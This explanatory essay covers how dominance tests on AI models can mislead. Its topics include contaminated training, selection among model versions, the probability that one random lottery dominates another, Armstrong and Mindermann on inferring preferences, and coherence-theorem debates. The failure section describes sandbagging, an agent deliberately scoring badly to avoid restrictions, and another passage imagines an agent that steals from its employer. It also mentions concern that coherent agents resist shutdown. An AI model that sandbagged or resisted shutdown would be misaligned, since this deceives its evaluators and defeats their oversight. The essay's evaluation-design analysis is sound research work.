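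A better experiment would keep whole kinds of task out of training, as well as particular numbers. A developer could train one copy of a model on dominance items about lotteries for money, train a second copy on arithmetic for the same time, and then give both the supplier task with its four files. The second copy is a useful comparison because Ge and colleagues linked mathematical training to steadier choices. If both copies improved equally, the developer would have no reason to credit the dominance items.

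### Training on the test

A low violation rate is informative partly because nobody has trained the model to produce it. Once a developer trains the model on similar items, a good score may show only that it has learned those items. Using the same program to generate items with new numbers doesn't solve this, because a model that has learned the program's patterns will do well on those too.

Using the test to choose between versions of a model has a similar effect, even if the items never enter the training data. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 3%, and tests each on 100 new items. The chance that a given version has no violations is 4.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is 62%. If the developer releases that version and reports its perfect score, customers will think it is better than the others, although its true violation rate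 is also 3%.

The developer can still train on dominance if someone else keeps a separate test with different layouts and tasks, and uses it only on the final version. The developer should also disclose the training. A customer may welcome it, but needs to know that the model's score on ordinary items is no longer independent evidence.

### Consequences that the items leave out

Training can also penalise a model for acting on information that the grader doesn't use. Suppose one supplier is more likely to deliver by any given date, but an email mentions that its parts have failed safety checks. A grading program that uses only the delivery times will mark this supplier as the right answer. A model that chooses the other supplier for safety reasons gets no reward, and after thousands of similar items it may learn to ignore such warnings. A person who reviews the choice later can correct an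 evaluation score, but by then a faulty training reward has already changed the model.

The labels may also depend on whose probabilities the developer uses. In a comment on *The Shutdown Problem*, a reader asks whose beliefs should determine the averages in timestep dominance, and suggests that using the agent's own would make the principle even harder to instil. Ordinary dominance items can avoid most of this difficulty by using a draw from numbered tickets.

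Developers can reduce the risk by stating in some training items that nothing else matters and leaving that statement out of others. In some of the items without it, a warning about safety or fraud should make the apparently dominated option the right answer. Developers could also let the model ask the user before it chooses. These items need more human judgment than lotteries for money, so training on them loses some of the ease that made dominance attractive as a training signal.

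## What does passing or failing show about an AI system?

Passing shows that a system can recognise the better option in the kinds of choices the test contains. It is weak evidence about the system's other choices, and no evidence that its goals are good. Failure can come from faulty reasoning, a goal other than the stated one, or a deliberate attempt to score badly.

### How little dominance rules out

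Suppose we create two random lotteries, each with n equally likely prizes. We draw all 2n prizes independently from the same continuous distribution, so no two are equal. The chance that one of them dominates the other is 2/(n + 1), the formula used earlier for two suppliers' delivery logs.

| Prizes in each lottery | Chance that one dominates |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

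We can see why by listing all the prizes from best to worst and labeling each one A or B after its lottery. Every order of the labels is equally likely. A dominates B if, at every point down the list, at least as many As as Bs have appeared. With three prizes each, there are 20 possible orders, and A dominates in five of them: AAABBB, AABABB, AABBAB, ABAABB and ABABAB. B dominates in the five orders with the letters swapped, so one lottery dominates in 10 of the 20.

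For any n, it is easier to count the orders in which A does not dominate. Each of these has a first point at which the Bs outnumber the As by one. Swap every label after that point, and the result is an order with n + 1 Bs and n − 1 As. Every order of that kind comes from exactly one of the originals. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the share of orders in which A does not dominate is

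C(2n, n − 1) / C(2n, n) = n/(n + 1)

That leaves a chance of 1/(n + 1) that A dominates B. B has the same chance of dominating A, and they can't both dominate, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(n + 1).

*On Galton's Rank Order Test* (Sarkadi, 1961) gives a simple proof of a more detailed theorem by Chung and Feller. When two lotteries' prizes, n in each, are paired by rank, the number of ranks at which A is ahead is equally likely to be any count from 0 to n. Dominance requires a count of 0 or n. With 100 prizes each, A is as likely to be ahead at all 100 ranks as at exactly 50.

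Only the order of the prizes counts, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. But dominance is much more common when the options aren't independent, and real options are often variations on each other, such as the same product at two prices.

Even so, agents with perfect scores can make very different choices. One agent might always take the lottery with the higher worst prize, and another the lottery with the higher best prize. Neither picks a dominated lottery from these random pairs, so both get perfect scores. But they disagree whenever the same lottery has both the best and the worst of all the prizes. If each lottery has n prizes, the chance of this is (n − 1)/(2n − 1), or 49.7% when n is 100.

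A low violation rate can also mean little if nobody selected the choices to include a dominated option. On random pairs of lotteries with 100 prizes each, an agent that tossed a coin would choose a dominated lottery only 1% of the time, and an agent that always chose the lottery with the lower average prize would do so 2% of the time. An evaluator studying an agent's everyday decisions therefore has to count how many of them included a dominated option, as Williams did with the students' budget choices.

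### Why a pass is not evidence of good goals

Dominance depends on a ranking of outcomes, and an agent can obey it even if its ranking is harmful. Suppose an agent wants to steal as much as it can from its employer, and one scheme gives it a better chance than another of reaching every sum. If the agent obeys dominance, it takes the better scheme and steals more effectively. The same agent could also pass an ordinary test about a client's money, since choosing G+ for the client doesn't reduce how much it can steal from its employer.

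Without a stated goal, every agent would pass the test, even one that always chose G−. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Once the evaluator fixes a ranking of outcomes, a pass shows that the agent's choices fitted that ranking on the items tested. The agent may still follow a different ranking when it has more to gain.

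### Three readings of a failure

Suppose we tell an agent that more money is better and it still chooses G− every time. It may want more money but compare the lotteries badly. It may compare them correctly but want less money, or want something else that G− provides. Or it may know that G+ is the right answer and choose G− to look less capable, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Researchers often call this *sandbagging*.

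*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between such explanations. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

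Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some of them are among the simplest. One is that the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does. Another reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so that an agent that wants money and pursues it well becomes one that hates money and always acts against its own goals. The reversed version is about as simple as the original. Simplicity here depends on the programming language used to measure it, so the argument is limited to languages that seem reasonable.

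Adding more test items can't solve the problem either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or planning that observation can't supply. Some are easy to accept in a dominance test. For example, we can assume that an agent with more room to calculate will usually choose more in line with its goals. The explanations then predict different results when the evaluator changes the test:

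| Change to the test | Reasoning slip | Wants less money | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| More room to calculate | fewer dominated choices | no change | little change |
| Split layout instead of merged | fewer dominated choices | no change | little change |
| Instructions now ask for the smallest sum | still errs on merged pairs | chooses correctly | still errs |
| Agent believes that nobody will use the score | no change | no change | fewer dominated choices |

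These predictions are rough. An agent that sandbags well could fail only the hard items, and its failures would look just like reasoning slips. It might also disbelieve what the evaluator tells it about the score.

A score well below chance is more informative. Suppose an agent picks the dominated lottery in 70 of 100 split pairs, with the options in random order. Guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 25,000 tests, so the agent can probably tell which lottery is better. It might be sandbagging, want less money, or have misread the instructions. The same score on merged recipe pairs would be much weaker evidence that the agent can tell, because people choose the dominated lottery in those pairs about 70% of the time without knowing it is worse.

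Researchers could also train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which lottery is better, using pairs that the model gets right, and then test it on pairs that the model gets wrong. If the classifier still identified the better lottery, it would be less likely that the model had failed to compare them. But a model can hold information that it doesn't use in its choice. The developer's training records may help explain the wrong choices, for instance by showing that training rewarded the model for choosing options that look safe.

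Some apparent failures come from the form of the question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who supply preference data for AI training usually have to choose one of two answers, even when they can't compare them. A fully rational person can then appear to make random errors. An evaluator can avoid this by using outcomes on one scale, or by letting the agent answer that it has no preference.

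### Could a hidden fallback explain the choice?

An agent might have a fallback that the evaluator doesn't know about. Suppose it can choose between £40 for sure and an even chance of £0 or £70. A risk-neutral agent should take the £40, because the gamble averages only £35. But if it can exchange any result for £30 afterwards, the gamble pays £30 or £70 and averages £50, so it should gamble. An evaluator who didn't know about the £30 would see this choice and wrongly conclude that the agent had made a mistake or liked risk.

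Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, study fallbacks of this kind, which they call *outside options*. The chooser sees the result of the lottery and the value of the fallback before deciding which to keep. If v(x) is the utility of outcome x and k is the utility of the fallback, the chooser acts as if the utility of x were

u(x) = average of max{v(x), k} over the possible values of k

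This function never falls as v(x) rises. Its slope is the probability that the fallback is no better than x, so the function gets steeper as outcomes improve. A fallback therefore always makes the chooser less risk-averse. Under mild conditions, a fallback can also explain any reduction in risk aversion.

However, a fallback can't explain a dominated choice. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that an option dominated when we ignore the fallback is still dominated when we include it. For two options, this is because in any state where A is at least as good as B, the better of A and the fallback is at least as good as the better of B and the fallback. The only exception is a fallback so good that it makes the options equal. With a guaranteed £96 to fall back on, nobody has a reason to prefer G+ to G−.

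The result concerns dominance state by state, and doesn't always hold for first-order dominance. Suppose one ticket pays £11 if a fair coin lands tails and another pays £10 if it lands heads. The tails ticket first-order dominates the heads ticket. But if the agent can take £20 instead of the ticket's payout when the coin lands tails, the tails ticket gives it £20 or nothing, while the heads ticket gives it £20 or £10, so it should take the heads ticket. If the fallback is independent of the lotteries, a first-order dominated ticket can't be the better choice, because u never falls as outcomes improve.

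Curello and colleagues also count an option as dominated if a random mixture of other options has a higher expected utility in every state. Suppose one ticket pays £10 on heads, another pays £10 on tails, and a third pays £4 either way. Picking one of the first two at random pays £5 on average whichever way the coin lands, so a risk-neutral agent should never take the third. But a cautious agent might reasonably prefer the certain £4, so an evaluator who doesn't want to assume a particular attitude to risk should count only dominance by a single option.

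The result also does not cover a fallback that comes with only one option, such as a refund from one supplier. The refund is an unlisted consequence of choosing that supplier, and it can make an apparently dominated choice correct.

### Must agents that avoid dominated strategies maximise expected utility?

AI safety researchers have long argued that capable AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers because any other system would sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, a plan that is worse for it than another available plan in some respect and better in none. If so, selecting models that avoid dominated results could also select for expected-utility maximisers.

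In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent without consistent exchange rates can always be shown to waste something. In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges could explain all her trades.

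His example for risky choices uses preferences like those that Allais described. A woman prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether she gets to play. A switch is set to the $1 million prize, and for a penny she can change it to the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, changing the switch gives her a 45% chance of $5 million instead of a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to change it back, and ends up two cents poorer than if she had left the switch alone.

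She could avoid this loss by looking ahead. If she knows she will change the switch back, she has no reason to pay the first penny. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and not proofs. For a proof, he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite proves what they say it does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents accept sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, though it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and *complete* (for any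 two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent).

Completeness rules out cases like the ski and beach holidays, where adding a dollar to one doesn't settle the choice. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser. It could trade its way to a worse version of what it started with, but its preferences never force it to make every trade in the sequence. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

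The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every option the agent could still reach were worse than something it had given up. An agent that knows what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences would have foreseen this and not made the first trade.

One reader replied under the article that coherence theorems do exist, and gave an example. If an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of switches, then its preferences can't be circular. The reader acknowledged that having a price for every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it shows only that the agent's preferences have no cycles, not that the agent maximises expected utility. They ended up largely agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier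 writers had made an error or just left out an assumption. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and reports a proof that it is false in general.

### Do agents have a reason to fill the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with gaps can do better by filling them. Their agent is a committee of two people who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping:

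| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their committee can't rank anchovy against either. Suppose the committee starts with an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. Someone then offers it anchovy if it has mushroom, or pepperoni if it has anchovy. One member or the other vetoes each swap, so the committee still ends with an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If both members had agreed in advance to give up their vetoes, the committee would have had an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. David's average would have risen from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

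The new lottery first-order dominates the old one, even under Russell's repaired definition, because it replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. So an agent can follow a dominated policy without making a mistake in any single swap. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents will therefore tend to commit to more complete preferences. In general, the commitment has to be random, with probabilities that keep anchovy as likely as before.

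The paper lists several weaknesses in the argument. The two members must agree about which offers are likely to come. They must also look ahead when they make the agreement, although the model assumes they don't look ahead when they trade.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal reply for agents that do look ahead. Under its rule, an agent compares whole plans and picks one that no other plan beats. In the pizza example, the agent would not refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better for David and John. It could accept anchovy in place of mushroom as part of the better plan without starting to prefer anchovy. The paper proves that agents following the rule avoid dominated plans and never have to fill all the gaps in their preferences, even when new options appear unexpectedly.

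This reply seems to refute the claim that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still gives a reason to expect some pressure towards complete preferences, particularly if the agent doesn't plan ahead and a developer or training process adjusts it.

### What this means for choosing between models

On either view, tests that contain only single choices between lotteries for money shouldn't select for expected-utility maximisers. Rank-dependent agents pass these tests too. And because the outcomes all lie on one scale, the tests don't show whether an agent has gaps in its preferences over other kinds of outcomes.

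If Yudkowsky is right, a developer who tests models on several choices combined, and keeps only those that avoid every dominated strategy, will end up with models that behave like expected-utility maximisers. Thornley notes that writers who accept this argument often expect such agents to seek power and resist shutdown. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also argues that there is pressure in this direction, although it accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* gave coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, but warned that the standard picture assumes unlimited computing power.

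If Thornley is right, a developer can select against dominated strategies and keep the gaps in a model's preferences, including those his shutdown proposal relies on, as long as the scoring doesn't penalize the gaps. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimates language models' utilities from their choices, calls preferences coherent only if they are complete and transitive. Selecting for this kind of coherence would remove models with gaps even if they never followed a dominated strategy. So would a test that counted choosing Hare's left box as a mistake.

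A developer can check whether selection has removed the gaps by offering the model two options it couldn't originally compare, first with a small improvement to one and then with the same improvement to the other instead. If the model now takes the improved option every time, it behaves as if it were indifferent between the originals, and the gap has probably closed.
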